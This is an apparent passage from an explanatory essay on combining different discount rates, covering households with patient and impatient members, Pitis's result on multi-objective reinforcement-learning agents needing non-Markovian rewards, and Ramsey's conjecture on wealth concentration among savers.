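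The formula ensures that the household carries out its bargain, but with equal starting weights the bargain favors the patient member. The patient member would give up only 2% of the initial stock to have sole control instead, while the impatient member would give up 54%. The impatient member would also prefer a household that recalculates every day. If the household recalculates daily when the members fail to agree, both prefer the changing weights only when the patient member's starting weight is between about 0.17 and 0.35. Even from 0.17, that member's weight rises to 0.81 after ten periods.

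There will also be a strong temptation to reopen the agreement. If the members reset their weights to equality once, in period 10, and then let them change as before, the impatient member gains as much as it would from a stock one-third larger, while the patient member loses only about 2%. A considerate patient member might well agree to this. But if the weights were reset every period, the patient member would lose about 17% of the stock compared with having sole control.

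The story of the twins supports holding the impatient member to the bargain, but less strongly than it first appears to. Ada had a better decade than Bertha because she spent her own share, whereas the members of this household have always consumed the same amounts, so the impatient member has gained only a policy closer to the one they wanted. On the other hand, as Pakhnin notes, the impatient member still consumes after losing influence over shared consumption. In period 20 that member consumes 59, compared with 0.9 if they had controlled the stock alone.

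Another difficulty is that the household has to remember when it began. Suppose two households have the same members and the same stock today, but one started ten periods ago and the other has just started. The older household will consume 5.2% of its stock and the new one 8.6%. An inheritance provides an obvious starting date, but many households and committees don't have one.

### Counting the members' future selves

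The impatient member of period 10 might say that the member of period 0 had no right to bargain for them. Feng and Ke's *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (2018) uses a weaker form of unanimity that also includes later generations' preferences, so the composite's objective can take such claims into account. In a supplement, Feng and Ke also interpret later generations as a person's future selves.

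Their method can turn a discount factor of 0.70 into one of 0.80. The planner gives the present self a weight of 1, the next period's self a weight of 0.1, the one after that 0.08, and so on, with each weight 0.8 times the one before. Utility one period ahead then counts for 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. Utility two periods ahead counts for 0.49 + 0.07 + 0.08 = 0.64, or 0.8². Later selves raise the discount factor because they care about their own period and later ones, but not earlier ones. The planner can also choose their weights to cancel the present bias that comes from adding up members with different discount factors.

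Feng and Ke prove that, with a shared utility function and a finite horizon, this works for any single factor above the least patient member's. However, some selves may get only a tiny weight. Suppose the planner uses a factor of 0.80 for members with factors of 0.95 and 0.70, and the weights on their present selves sum to one. The patient member's present self contributes 0.95ᵗ times its weight to the planner's valuation of utility t periods ahead, and that contribution cannot exceed 0.8ᵗ. So its weight can be at most 18% if the planner looks ten periods ahead, and 0.02% if the planner looks fifty ahead.

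Feng and Ke's supplement includes a theorem that, with an infinite horizon, the planner's long-run discount factor must be at least as high as that of the most patient member, however small the positive weight is. In the running example, a planner with a single factor who counts everyone's future selves would have to consume 5% of the stock or less from the first period. The impatient member would get no extra consumption at the start, and would be better off with the changing weights. The planner also has to be more patient than the most patient member if the members' utility functions are sufficiently different and the horizon is long, even if it is finite. Feng and Ke take this as support for using a discount rate close to zero in public policy.

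The other drawback is that the planner may overrule everyone present. Feng and Ke give the example of a selfish generation that unanimously wants to sacrifice the environment for its own consumption.

Billot and Qu's *Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency* also disregards some unanimous preferences, but without bringing in future selves. It describes a couple, Ana and Bob, who both prefer not to have a child. Patient Ana would enjoy the baby but dreads the adult, while impatient Bob would dislike caring for the baby but enjoy the adult. Billot and Qu call this agreement spurious, and suggest that unanimity should count only if it would survive any exchange of discount factors among the members. To get a time-consistent composite, they apply this test only to streams that differ in the same two periods. The composite can then use a weighted average of its members' discount factors. The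 earlier objection to averaging relied on an offer spread over three periods, and it no longer applies only because the composite no longer has to accept such offers when every member wants them.

### Judging a plan by the member who values it least

Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *On Multiple Discount Rates*, consider how to choose when there are several discount rates and no agreed way to average them. They had in mind governments whose expert advisers disagree, and they cite a survey by the economist Martin Weitzman in which more than 2,000 economists recommended discount rates averaging about 4%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Their results lead to a weighted sum, a rule that judges each stream by its lowest valuation, or a mixture of the two, depending on which principles of fairness one accepts.

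The lowest-valuation rule gives a stream of utilities x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on the smallest value of

(1 − β)(x₀ + βx₁ + β²x₂ + …)

for any member's β. The factor 1 − β ensures that all the members value a constant stream equally. The rule therefore respects unanimity without fixing any welfare weights, and it satisfies a weaker form of stationarity. If the household prefers some stream to a constant one, it would also prefer to switch to that stream after one more period of the constant one. Chambers and Echenique think of the constant stream as the status quo, which a household should be as willing to leave tomorrow as today. They do not require the ranking of two uneven streams to survive a delay.

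As a result, the household can still reverse its choices. Suppose its members have discount factors of 0.2 and 0.8, and it must choose between 1 unit of utility tomorrow and 2 units the day after. Today the members' lowest valuations are 0.16 for the 1 unit and 0.064 for the 2 units, so the household plans to take the 1 unit. Tomorrow the lowest valuations will be 0.20 and 0.32, so it will wait for the 2 units. Today's choice depends on the impatient member's low valuation of the 2 units, while tomorrow's depends on the patient member's low valuation of the 1 unit. This reversal favours waiting, which is the opposite of present bias.

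The choice can also depend on payments that the household will receive whatever it chooses. Chambers and Echenique show that the same household prefers the 2 units from the outset if it also gets 5 units today. The impatient member is then content with either stream, so the patient member's lower valuation determines the choice.

In the running example, the lowest-valuation rule favours the impatient member. That member values a growing stream of consumption less than the patient one does, so the household raises early consumption until the two valuations are equal. It plans to consume about 28% of the stock at first and reduce the share towards 5% later, a plan worth 2.96 to each member on the per-period scale. But if the household reapplies the rule each period, it consumes 28% every time and never reaches the lower shares, so the stock shrinks by 14% per period. The impatient member then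 gets 2.99 and the patient member about 0.5, although consuming a constant 16.7 would have given each of them 2.81.

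## An artificial agent with a work objective and a play objective

A designer who gives one artificial agent several objectives faces the household's problem if some objectives discount the future more heavily than others. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, studies this problem for reinforcement learning. In Pitis's example, an agent can either work or play at each step. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 under the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. Working gives a reward of 0.3 under the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent weights the two objectives equally.

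Playing forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00, and working forever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00. The best plan is to play once and then work forever, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20. Seen from the start, playing at step t adds 0.5 × 0.5ᵗ to the total, and working adds 0.3 × 0.9ᵗ. Playing adds more at step 0 (0.5 against 0.3), but working adds more at step 1 (0.27 against 0.25) and at every later step.

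But an agent that decides afresh at each step treats every step as step 0. It always plays now and plans to start working at the next step, so it plays forever and scores 1.00. This present bias comes from averaging different discount factors, and here it makes the agent lose more than two-thirds of the score it could have had.

### Why the agent needs a memory

Researchers usually describe the world of such an agent as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each possible next state, the reward for each action, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. Pitis's example has one state and two actions.

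An agent with a single discount factor can always do as well as possible by looking only at its current state, but an agent with two factors cannot always do so. In the work-and-play example, an agent without a memory must use the same probability p of playing at every step. It then scores p × 1.00 + (1 − p) × 3.00, which is at most 3.00. To score 3.20, it must remember whether it has already played.

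Researchers knew about this difficulty well before Pitis. In *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz (1994) studied agents that maximize a sum of rewards with different discount factors. They showed that in some problems, even with finitely many states and actions, every policy that ignores the date falls short of the optimum by at least some fixed amount. Pitis adds an argument about which ways of combining objectives are reasonable.

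### The impossibility theorem

Pitis's axioms amount to the following requirements:

- The agent compares uncertain outcomes by their expected utility.
- Its ranking of plans depends on its current state, and not on how it got there.
- If two plans start with the same action, it ranks them in the same order before and after taking that action.
- Events sufficiently far in the future make almost no difference to it.
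- It respects the Pareto principle with regard to its objectives.

Each objective also meets the first four requirements on its own. Pitis proves that the agent can meet all five only if every objective with a positive weight has the same discount factor.

The main step of the proof is short. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that expected utility and the Pareto principle together lead to a weighted sum. Since the agent's ranking cannot depend on its history, the weights must stay the same from step to step. Now take two plans that start with the same action. Let Δₚ be the difference between what they are worth to the play objective from the next step on, and let Δ_w be the same difference for the work objective. Choose the plans so that the agent will be indifferent between them at the next step:

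wₚΔₚ + w_wΔ_w = 0

One step earlier, the immediate rewards are the same and cancel out, and each objective discounts its own difference by its own factor. To be consistent, the agent must be indifferent at this point too:

wₚβₚΔₚ + w_wβ_wΔ_w = 0

Multiplying the first equation by β_w and subtracting it from the second leaves

wₚΔₚ(βₚ − β_w) = 0

The play objective has a positive weight and assigns the two plans different values, so βₚ must equal β_w. The same argument applies to any other pair of objectives.

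For instance, suppose a change of plan would give the play objective one more unit of value from the next step on and the work objective one unit less. With equal weights, the agent will be indifferent to the change at the next step, but today it values it at 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 and would give something up to rule it out.

Because each objective has its own rewards, the result is closer to Zuber's theorem about separate streams of consumption than to Jackson and Yariv's theorem about shared ones.

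### One running number per objective

Pitis drops the requirement that the agent's ranking not depend on its history. The agent keeps a number for each objective, which starts at the objective's weight. After every step, the agent multiplies this number by the objective's discount factor. It multiplies each new reward by its objective's current number and adds up the results.

| Step | Play's number | Value of playing | Work's number | Value of working | Choice |
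|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.30 | play |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.27 | work |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.81 | 0.243 | work |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.59 | 0.177 | work |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.35 | 0.105 | work |

The agent now carries out its plan and scores 3.20. If we rescale the numbers to sum to one, they follow the weight-shifting rule from the story of the twins. If the discount factors vary with the agent's situation, each number is the product of all the factors so far and depends on what has happened as well as how much time has passed.

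The agent's reward is no longer Markovian, because the same action in the same state counts for more or less depending on the past. But if we add the running numbers to the state, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process again, and standard methods apply. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024), a paper about AI systems that serve many people, cites Pitis's result as one reason such systems may need rewards that depend on a whole history.

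The repair leaves the agent's own discount factor undetermined. Suppose it discounts its combined reward by some factor γ and multiplies each objective's running number by βᵢ/γ at every step instead of βᵢ. The γ's cancel, so the agent makes the same choices whatever γ is. With γ = 0.9, work's number stays at 1 and play's falls by 44% per step. With γ = 0.5, play's number stays at 1 and work's grows by 80% per step. A programmer might prefer 0.9 because it keeps the numbers from growing without limit, but it doesn't make the agent more patient, because only the ratio between the numbers affects its choices.

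The axioms also do not determine the starting weights. If the agent first converts both objectives to a per-period scale by multiplying each by 1 − β, it plays four times before it starts working. The axioms do not determine the date from which to count either.

### How the patient objective takes over

When the agent's choices affect which states it can reach later, it cannot choose by comparing today's two rewards alone. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the best plan for an agent that acts for several people, called principals, and maximizes the sum of their discounted rewards.

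In the example, Alice and Bob run a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once, which costs each of them $1 million that year and raises their earnings to $6 million a year from the next year on. Alice has a discount factor of 2/3 and wants to expand at once. Bob has a factor of 1/3 and never wants to expand.

| Expansion | Value to Alice ($ million) | Value to Bob ($ million) | Total |
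|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The best plan is to wait two years and then expand. An agent without a memory can do somewhat better by choosing at random than by expanding immediately or never expanding. If it expands each year with a probability of one-quarter, the expected total is 13.67. But an agent that recalculates every year with equal weights always finds that waiting two more years is best, so it never expands.

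Bahmani and colleagues prove that, after a finite number of steps, the best plan always does what is best for the most patient principal. From then on, the other principals' preferences only break ties, with the more patient principals coming first. This happens because a less patient principal's gain from any departure from this policy shrinks faster with delay than the most patient principal's loss does. Their algorithm first finds this long-run policy, then works backwards from the step where it takes over to see which earlier departures are worthwhile. In *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, Feinberg and Shwartz had found a similar pattern for agents that must also satisfy constraints, where an optimal policy stops depending on the date from some step onward.

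The takeover can be slow if the principals are almost equally patient. In one of Bahmani and colleagues' examples, with discount factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, it takes more than 700 steps. If the factors are not too close together, the algorithm finds the best plan in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The problem is harder if the agent must act without a memory. Deciding whether such an agent can reach a given total is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

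### The first moment's rule and two compromises

The running numbers keep the agent consistent by applying its initial preferences at every later step. At step 0, the agent will play if the reward for playing is more than 0.3. At step 10, the reward would have to be more than 107, and at step 20, more than 38,000. A new agent with the same objectives would still play for a reward of 0.5.

This may be acceptable if the agent's objectives belong to one person who chose them at the start. But Pitis also has in mind AI systems that serve successive generations, where the first users would be deciding for later ones. Pitis considers two compromises that give later moments more influence. The agent could commit to its plan for only N steps and then start again with the original weights. Or it could use what Pitis calls historical discounting, which gives up some consistency in return for fairness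 between generations.

A simple version of historical discounting counts the preferences of all moments up to the present, but multiplies their influence by a factor η for each step that they lie in the past. The running number for each objective then starts at 1 and changes by

yᵢ(t + 1) = 1 + ηβᵢ × yᵢ(t)

The 1 stands for the newest moment's preferences. If η is zero, only the present moment counts and the agent plays forever. The next table shows the results of applying both compromises to work and play, scored by the preferences of step 0.

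| Arrangement | What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Decides afresh each step | plays for ever | 1.00 |
| Commits for 2 steps | plays every second step | 2.09 |
| Commits for 5 steps | plays every fifth step | 2.78 |
| Commits for 10 steps | plays every tenth step | 3.04 |
| Historical discounting, η = 0.5 | plays for ever | 1.00 |
| Historical discounting, η = 0.8 | plays four times, then works for ever | 2.91 |
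| Historical discounting, η = 0.9 | plays three times, then works for ever | 3.06 |
| First moment rules | plays once, then works for ever | 3.20 |

Longer commitments raise the first moment's score, but not necessarily the scores of later moments. If the agent always follows the first moment's preferences, every later moment scores 3.00 by its own preferences, only 0.20 less than under its favourite plan. If the agent commits for ten steps at a time, the moment that starts each new commitment scores 3.04, while the nine in between score between 2.73 and 2.84. Those nine would all score higher if the agent never played again. In this example, later moments lose little when the agent follows the first moment's preferences, and they do far worse when it follows its current preferences at each step.

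Historical discounting with η = 0.9 is better for the early moments by their own preferences. The first three get 3.06, 3.18 and 3.20, and all later ones get 3.00. The tradeoff is that the agent twice breaks its plan to start working before it keeps it. The agent also needs a fairly long memory, because it never starts working if η is below two-thirds.

Both compromises give the patient member lasting influence but never complete control. In the example with a stock of 100, both produce growth between the rate for a household that recalculates every period and the rate for the patient member alone. A household that resets its equal weights every ten periods increases the stock by an average of 12.3% per period. A household that uses historical discounting with η = 0.9 eventually consumes 6.5% of the stock each period, and the stock grows by 12.2%.

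### Armstrong's long-term and short-term rewards

In *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (2017), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong had already described a person with the same structure as Pitis's agent. The person has a long-term reward and a short-term reward, such as the pleasure of food or drugs, which loses value much faster with delay. At each turn they recalculate the sum of the two. They make long-term plans but abandon them whenever a short-term reward comes within reach. Armstrong asks what a consistent version of this person would want, and finds none of the obvious answers satisfactory.

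One possibility is to freeze the person's present valuation of all future rewards, as in Pitis's running numerical example. Armstrong objects that this soon amounts to forgetting the short-term reward altogether. In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy defends freezing as correct by definition, because an agent that designs its successor will want the successor to have the agent's current preferences. That is true, but it applies at every moment. If Pitis's agent designed its successor at step 10, it would again want to play once before working for ever. Kosoy's argument therefore explains why an agent would freeze its preferences, but an outsider can't use it to decide which moment's preferences to freeze.

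Another possibility is to give both rewards the same discount factor. Armstrong warns that this greatly increases the long-run importance of the short-term reward. In the work-and-play example, it defeats the purpose. Play gives a reward of 0.5 at every step and work gives 0.3, so the consistent agent will play for ever whatever the common factor is.

Armstrong's last suggestion is to start from how the person sees their own life. Someone who sees their indulgences as sins may want to be rid of them, while someone who sees them as quirks may want to keep about as many as before. For the second person, the designer would choose a new reward that roughly reproduces their usual mix of pleasures with less waste. This seems closest to what many people want for themselves. It works best for someone who is only occasionally tempted. Pitis's agent can always play, so it has no history of work to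 reproduce.

### Later selves as other players

An agent might also deal with its inconsistency by predicting it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, study agents that receive a single stream of rewards and may change how they discount as they get older. Such an agent is time consistent only if, at every age, it gives future dates the same relative weights as it did at the start. Pitis's running numbers meet a similar condition for each objective separately.

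Lattimore and Hutter give an example of an inconsistent agent that cares only about the current step and the next one. It can collect a single reward, which grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on as it waits. It always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. If the agent foresees this, it can treat its future selves as players in a game and look for a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies that no self will want to depart from when its turn comes. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one always exists under their assumptions, but there may be several. In this example, the agent collects 1/2 at once in one equilibrium and 2/3 at the next step in another.

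The work-and-play agent has the same difficulty. Foresight makes the better outcome possible but does not guarantee it, because it is also an equilibrium for every self to play. Suppose that, after the agent has played once, each self expects its successors to work as long as no other self plays, and to play forever if one does. Working is then worth 3.00 and playing is worth 1.00, so each self works.

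Foresight does not lead the agent to expand Alice and Bob's hotel. Expanding now is worth 13 to the agent, and waiting is worth at least 13.5 whatever its later selves do, so no self ever expands. The agent will invest only if it can bind itself or lets its weights change.

Finding an equilibrium can also be much harder than finding an optimal plan. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) proves that computing an equilibrium is EXPTIME-hard for an agent that may abandon its plans because its discount factor changes over time. In the worst case, the time required grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

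Some recent methods let the policy depend on the date instead. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the discount factor vary by date and state transition, and proves that there is still an optimal policy that chooses one action for each state and date. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) reports that a time-consistent learner of this kind reached high rewards faster than an earlier method that ignored the date.

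Research on agents with several objectives has only partly addressed differences in discount rates. The formal model in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) gives each objective of a tool-using agent its own discount factor. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), which concerns automated systems that serve many people, lists differences in time preference as an open challenge.

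In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) define a multi-objective problem with one discount factor for all objectives, but they find another reason why such agents need to keep track of the past. Their example is an employer who assigns three workers to tasks that expose them to toxic substances. A large dose in one day can injure a worker immediately, while small doses can do harm as they build up over a month or years. Because the harm does not rise in proportion to the dose, the employer cannot add up the harm from each day, and needs to know how much each worker has already absorbed before assigning the next task.

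## Members who each save in a separate account

Members who consume privately can divide the stock into separate accounts and each save and spend as they like, as the twins Ada and Bertha did with their inheritance. The composite then makes no joint decisions, and its saving is the total of what its members save. The agent with a work objective and a play objective doesn't have this option, because it can take only one action at a time and so needs a single policy for both objectives.

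### Two accounts of 50

Suppose the two members in the running example start with 50 each, like the twins, and cannot draw on each other's accounts. As before, the patient member consumes 5% of what they control each period, and the impatient member 30%.

| Period | Patient member's account | Impatient member's account | Patient member's consumption | Impatient member's consumption | Share of total stock consumed |
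|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 17.5% |
| 1 | 57 | 42 | 2.9 | 12.6 | 15.6% |
| 5 | 96.3 | 20.9 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 185.4 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 6.1% |
| 20 | 687.2 | 1.5 | 34.4 | 0.5 | 5.1% |

The composite becomes steadily thriftier but never abandons a plan, because each account has one owner with one discount factor. The patient member ends up with almost the whole stock but never gains any say over how the impatient member spends the rest.

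Separate accounts also suit both members better than any common plan that gives them equal portions. Equal portions of a stock of 100 use 50 of the stock for each member, so either member could have provided the same stream from their own account, and each chose one they liked more. If the members instead pooled the 100 and consumed 8.6% of the stock each period in equal portions, the patient member would be as badly off as if they had lost 17% of their account, and the impatient member as if they had lost 47%. With separate accounts, neither member envies the other. As Hayashi (2020) notes in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, this is generally true of households that differ in patience but start with the same capital and earnings.

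Each period, saving and growth multiply a member's account by 1.2 times their discount factor. The 1.2 cancels when we compare the accounts, so after t periods

patient member's account / impatient member's account = (0.95/0.70)ᵗ

The ratio therefore rises by 36% per period. In a household that sets its welfare weights once and keeps to its plan, the patient member's weight relative to the impatient member's rises at the same rate. Here the same shift results from each member managing their own savings, without a rule for changing weights.

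A planner would choose these two streams if the impatient member's starting welfare weight were six times the patient member's. At every date, a planner divides consumption so that a little more would add the same amount to the weighted sum of utilities whichever member received it. With logarithmic utility, this means dividing the first period's consumption in proportion to the starting weights, and here the patient member consumes 2.5 and the impatient member 15. A planner with equal starting weights would instead divide the stock into accounts of about 86 for the patient member and 14 for the impatient member.

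Equal wealth therefore gives the members equal weights only on the per-period scale. A household that shares its consumption and recalculates every day on that scale also starts by consuming 17.5% of its stock, and this percentage never falls. With separate accounts, the percentage of the combined stock consumed falls over time because the more patient member owns more and more of it.

### Ramsey's conjecture

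Frank Ramsey ended his 1928 paper on saving by considering families who live for ever and discount the future at different rates. A family whose discount rate is below the rate of interest keeps raising its consumption, while a family whose rate is above it keeps cutting consumption. In equilibrium, every family must therefore have raised or cut its consumption as far as it can. Ramsey assumed that above some income more consumption adds nothing to utility, and he called this state bliss. He concluded that society would divide into two classes, with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Pakhnin traces similar ideas to John Rae in 1834 and Irving Fisher in 1907.

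Later versions leave out the state of bliss, so the thrifty always want more. A falling return stops them from accumulating without limit. In most economic models, each additional machine is less useful than the last because there are fewer workers to operate it, so the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. In the running example, by contrast, the stock grows by 20% per period however large it becomes.

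When the return is above 5.3%, the patient member's discount rate, that member keeps saving, which lowers the return. When it is below 5.3%, every member wants to run down their capital, which raises it again. The return can settle only at 5.3%, where the patient member is just willing to keep their capital intact. The impatient member would need a return of 43% to do the same, so they run any capital they have down to zero.

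A small difference in patience leads to the same result, but much more slowly. With logarithmic utility, no wages and equal starting wealth, a member with a discount factor of 0.95 owns 95% of the total wealth after ten periods if the other member's factor is 0.70, but only after about 280 periods if it is 0.94. If a period is a year, a family will change in many other ways over that time.

### Borrowing against future wages

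When members earn wages, it matters whether they can borrow. People can borrow against all their future earnings in Truman Bewley's 1982 model, but cannot borrow at all in Robert Becker's 1980 model. The most patient member ends up with all the capital in both models, but the impatient members fare very differently.

Suppose that the return has settled at 5.3%, and that the impatient member has no capital but earns a wage of 10 every period. At that return, all the member's wages, present and future, are worth 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200 today. A member who can borrow freely treats this as wealth and consumes 30% of it, or 60, in period 0. Consumption is then multiplied each period by 0.70 × 1.053 = 0.74. It drops below the wage in period 6, to 2.8 in period 10 and to 0.13 in period 20, as interest on the debt takes up nearly all of the wage. A member who cannot borrow consumes 10 in every period.

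Whether consumption eventually reaches zero depends on the utility function. Pakhnin explains that it reaches zero in finite time if marginal utility, the added value per unit of extra consumption, stays finite as consumption falls to zero. With logarithmic utility, marginal utility grows without limit as consumption falls, so consumption approaches zero but never reaches it.

In period 0, access to loans is worth as much to the impatient member as nearly tripling their wage for life, and the patient member would lend at slightly more than 5.3%. A ban on borrowing prevents an exchange that both want, which is why the outcome in Becker's model is not Pareto-optimal. But from period 4 on, the impatient member would rather have the debts cancelled and live on the wage alone.

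Pakhnin says bluntly that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, everyone except the most patient member starves to death. He argues that this makes Pareto optimality a problematic standard when people differ in patience. Defenders of the standard can reply that the borrower has already enjoyed the proceeds and knew what would follow. That reply is fairly convincing if the borrower is a single long-lived person, although a few good years may still not seem worth the later poverty. It is much less convincing for a family, because the people who repay are not the ones who borrowed and, as Hayashi points out, nobody is responsible for the family or generation they are born into.

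The outcome is also harsher than under shared consumption, because the gains from the patient member's saving go to the patient member alone.

### Does the economy get there?

Becker showed that his model has only one state in which nothing changes, with the most patient member owning everything. That does not prove that the economy will reach it. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, supply the proof for a model in which time runs continuously, as it did in Ramsey's paper. Their main assumptions are as follows:

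- There are finitely many households, and one of them is more patient than all the others.
- Each household discounts exponentially, supplies a constant amount of labour and cannot borrow.
- The value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises, and grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.
- Households foresee all future wages and returns, and none of them can influence these.
- The return on capital falls smoothly from infinity towards zero as capital accumulates.

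Under these assumptions, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite date, whatever the starting distribution, and everyone else lives on wages from then on. Total capital, the wage, the return and every household's consumption also approach their final levels. Mitra and Sorger also prove that total consumption could not be higher at some times without being lower at others. This property is weaker than Pareto optimality because it doesn't depend on how consumption is divided among households.

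The model behaves less predictably when time is divided into separate periods. In 1987, Becker and Ciprian Foias proved that every household except the most patient one will run out of capital again and again, but their result doesn't determine how much capital these households hold in between. In an example by Michael Stern, every household keeps returning to a substantial amount of capital for ever. *On Ramsey equilibrium* (Becker, Dubey and Mitra, 2014) gives an example in which even the most patient household repeatedly has no capital. Other researchers have found economies where the most patient household owns all the capital, but the total rises and falls in cycles or chaotically.

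An impatient member facing a constant wage and a return of 5.3% would never acquire capital, so these exceptions arise only if wages or returns keep fluctuating. A member with a discount factor of 0.70 who knows their wage is about to halve will save part of their current wage even at that return. The first unit they save is worth 0.70 × 1.053 × 2 = 1.47 times as much to them next period as it is now.

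Becker, Dubey and Mitra also give a condition on production that rules out the exceptions. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* describes the condition as requiring that the highest income any one household could have rises with the capital stock. The contrast with continuous time suggests that the exceptions depend on long gaps between decisions, during which the economy can overshoot its resting point. The exceptions cannot arise in the running example, where the return is constant and nobody earns a wage.

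### The group's discount rate

Someone who saw only the total consumption of the two account holders might ask what discount rate the pair was using. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, answer this for any group that divides its consumption Pareto-efficiently. They prove that the group behaves like a single agent whose discount rate at each moment is

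δ = (δ₁T₁ + δ₂T₂) / (T₁ + T₂)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the members' own rates. T measures a member's tolerance for fluctuations in consumption and equals −u′(c)/u″(c), where u′ is the value of a little extra consumption and u″ is how fast that value changes as consumption rises. A member with no tolerance insists on a smooth path and leaves all the adjusting to others, so the group's rate reflects only the others' patience.

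With logarithmic utility, a member's tolerance equals their consumption, so each member is weighted by how much they consume. In the running example, which has separate periods, the same reasoning gives an average of the two discount factors, weighted by consumption. In period 0 this average is (2.5 × 0.95 + 15 × 0.70)/17.5 = 0.74, or a discount rate of 36%. The group's rate falls to 24% in period 5, 12% in period 10 and 5.6% in period 20, approaching the patient member's 5.3%.

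A project that pays off early mainly affects the impatient member, who does most of the early consumption, while one that pays off in the distant future mainly affects the patient member. Gollier and Zeckhauser conclude that the group should evaluate long-term investments at the lowest discount rate among its members and short-term ones at a higher rate.

This falling rate depends on the date and not on the delay, so the group keeps to its plans, as a household with changing weights does. Seen from period 0, though, the falling rate looks just like present bias.

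The group's discount rate falls only if people become more tolerant of fluctuations as they consume more. Economists usually assume this, and it is true of logarithmic utility. The patient members' consumption then rises over time relative to the others', and so does their influence. The group's rate stays constant if tolerance does not change with consumption, and rises if tolerance falls as consumption grows.

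Gollier and Zeckhauser also show that the fall can be abrupt. In one of their examples, two members with rates of 20% and 5% hardly mind fluctuations (θ = 0.1 in the family of utility functions introduced earlier). The impatient member takes almost everything for the first few years and the patient one almost everything later. The group's rate stays near 20% for about seven years and then drops close to 5% within another five.

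In another example, a large population has discount rates that average 5% but come arbitrarily close to zero, so no member is the most patient. With θ = 2 and a particular choice of welfare weights, the group's rate after t years is 3/(t + 40). It starts at 7.5% and falls to 5% after 20 years and 3% after 60. A member with a rate of 5% consumes more each year for the first 20 years and less each year after that, once the group has become more patient than they are. Because there is always someone more patient, every member's share eventually shrinks, and nobody ends up with everything.

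The group's patience can also depend on its wealth. If tolerance rises faster with consumption among the patient members than among the impatient ones, extra wealth increases the patient members' influence and lowers the group's discount rate.

### When the most patient member does not end up with everything

In the running example, the most patient member eventually owns nearly everything because that member's account grows fastest. If the members differ in other ways too, the most patient member's account may not grow fastest. At a return of 20%, a member with a discount factor of 0.95 who is very reluctant to let consumption vary (θ = 4) will let it grow by only 3.3% per period. A less patient member with a factor of 0.90 and logarithmic utility will let it grow by 8%, and will eventually own nearly everything.

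Present bias can have the same effect. Drugeon and Wigniolle (2018), in *On a Simple Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting Agents*, study people who multiply all future utility by an additional factor b and then discount exponentially by a factor β. With logarithmic utility, such a person consumes the fraction

(1 − β) / (1 − β + bβ)

of their wealth, counting future wages, and whoever consumes the smallest fraction ends up with everything. If one member has β = 0.95 and b = 0.5, they consume 9.5% of their wealth each period. A member with β = 0.93 and no present bias consumes 7%, and so takes over in spite of caring less about the distant future. With some other utility functions, the winner also depends on the return on capital, and a change in technology can replace one eventual owner with another. Foresight can also cost a member the lead, since naive members save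 more than sophisticated ones when θ is below 1.

Population growth can keep wealth more widely spread. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) considers an economy where new people keep arriving without any wealth, and existing members ignore them when deciding how much to save. Under certain assumptions about production and utility, wealth per person settles into a pattern where either the most patient members own all the capital or some less patient members own part of it too. Less patient members can own capital because capital per person stays level only if existing owners keep accumulating it to make up for newcomers who have none, and they do so only if the return stays above the most patient members' discount rate. If the return stays at 12%, for instance, someone with a discount factor of 0.90 (a discount rate of about 11%)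 will also save.

In Andolfatto and Redekop's *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (1998), people die at random and leave their fortunes to heirs whose patience is unrelated to their own. With a return of 20% and a 5% chance of dying each period, a person accumulates wealth if their discount factor is above 1/(1.2 × 0.95), or about 0.88. Patient people who live long become rich, but eventually the fortune passes to an heir who runs it down. The distribution of wealth therefore stays spread out, although the proof also imposes an upper limit on how much anyone can own. Andolfatto and Redekop believe they could match any distribution of wealth by choosing suitable discount factors. Such a match would be weak evidence for the model, but the model also predicts how wealth should change with age, which is easier to check.

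So far each living member's patience has been fixed. Hayashi reviews models in which it depends on how much people consume or own. If consuming more makes people less patient, a patient member's discount rate rises with their consumption until it equals the return on capital. Several members can then keep some wealth, each at the level where their discount rate equals that return. If wealth makes people more patient, small differences grow, and the poor can get stuck in poverty.

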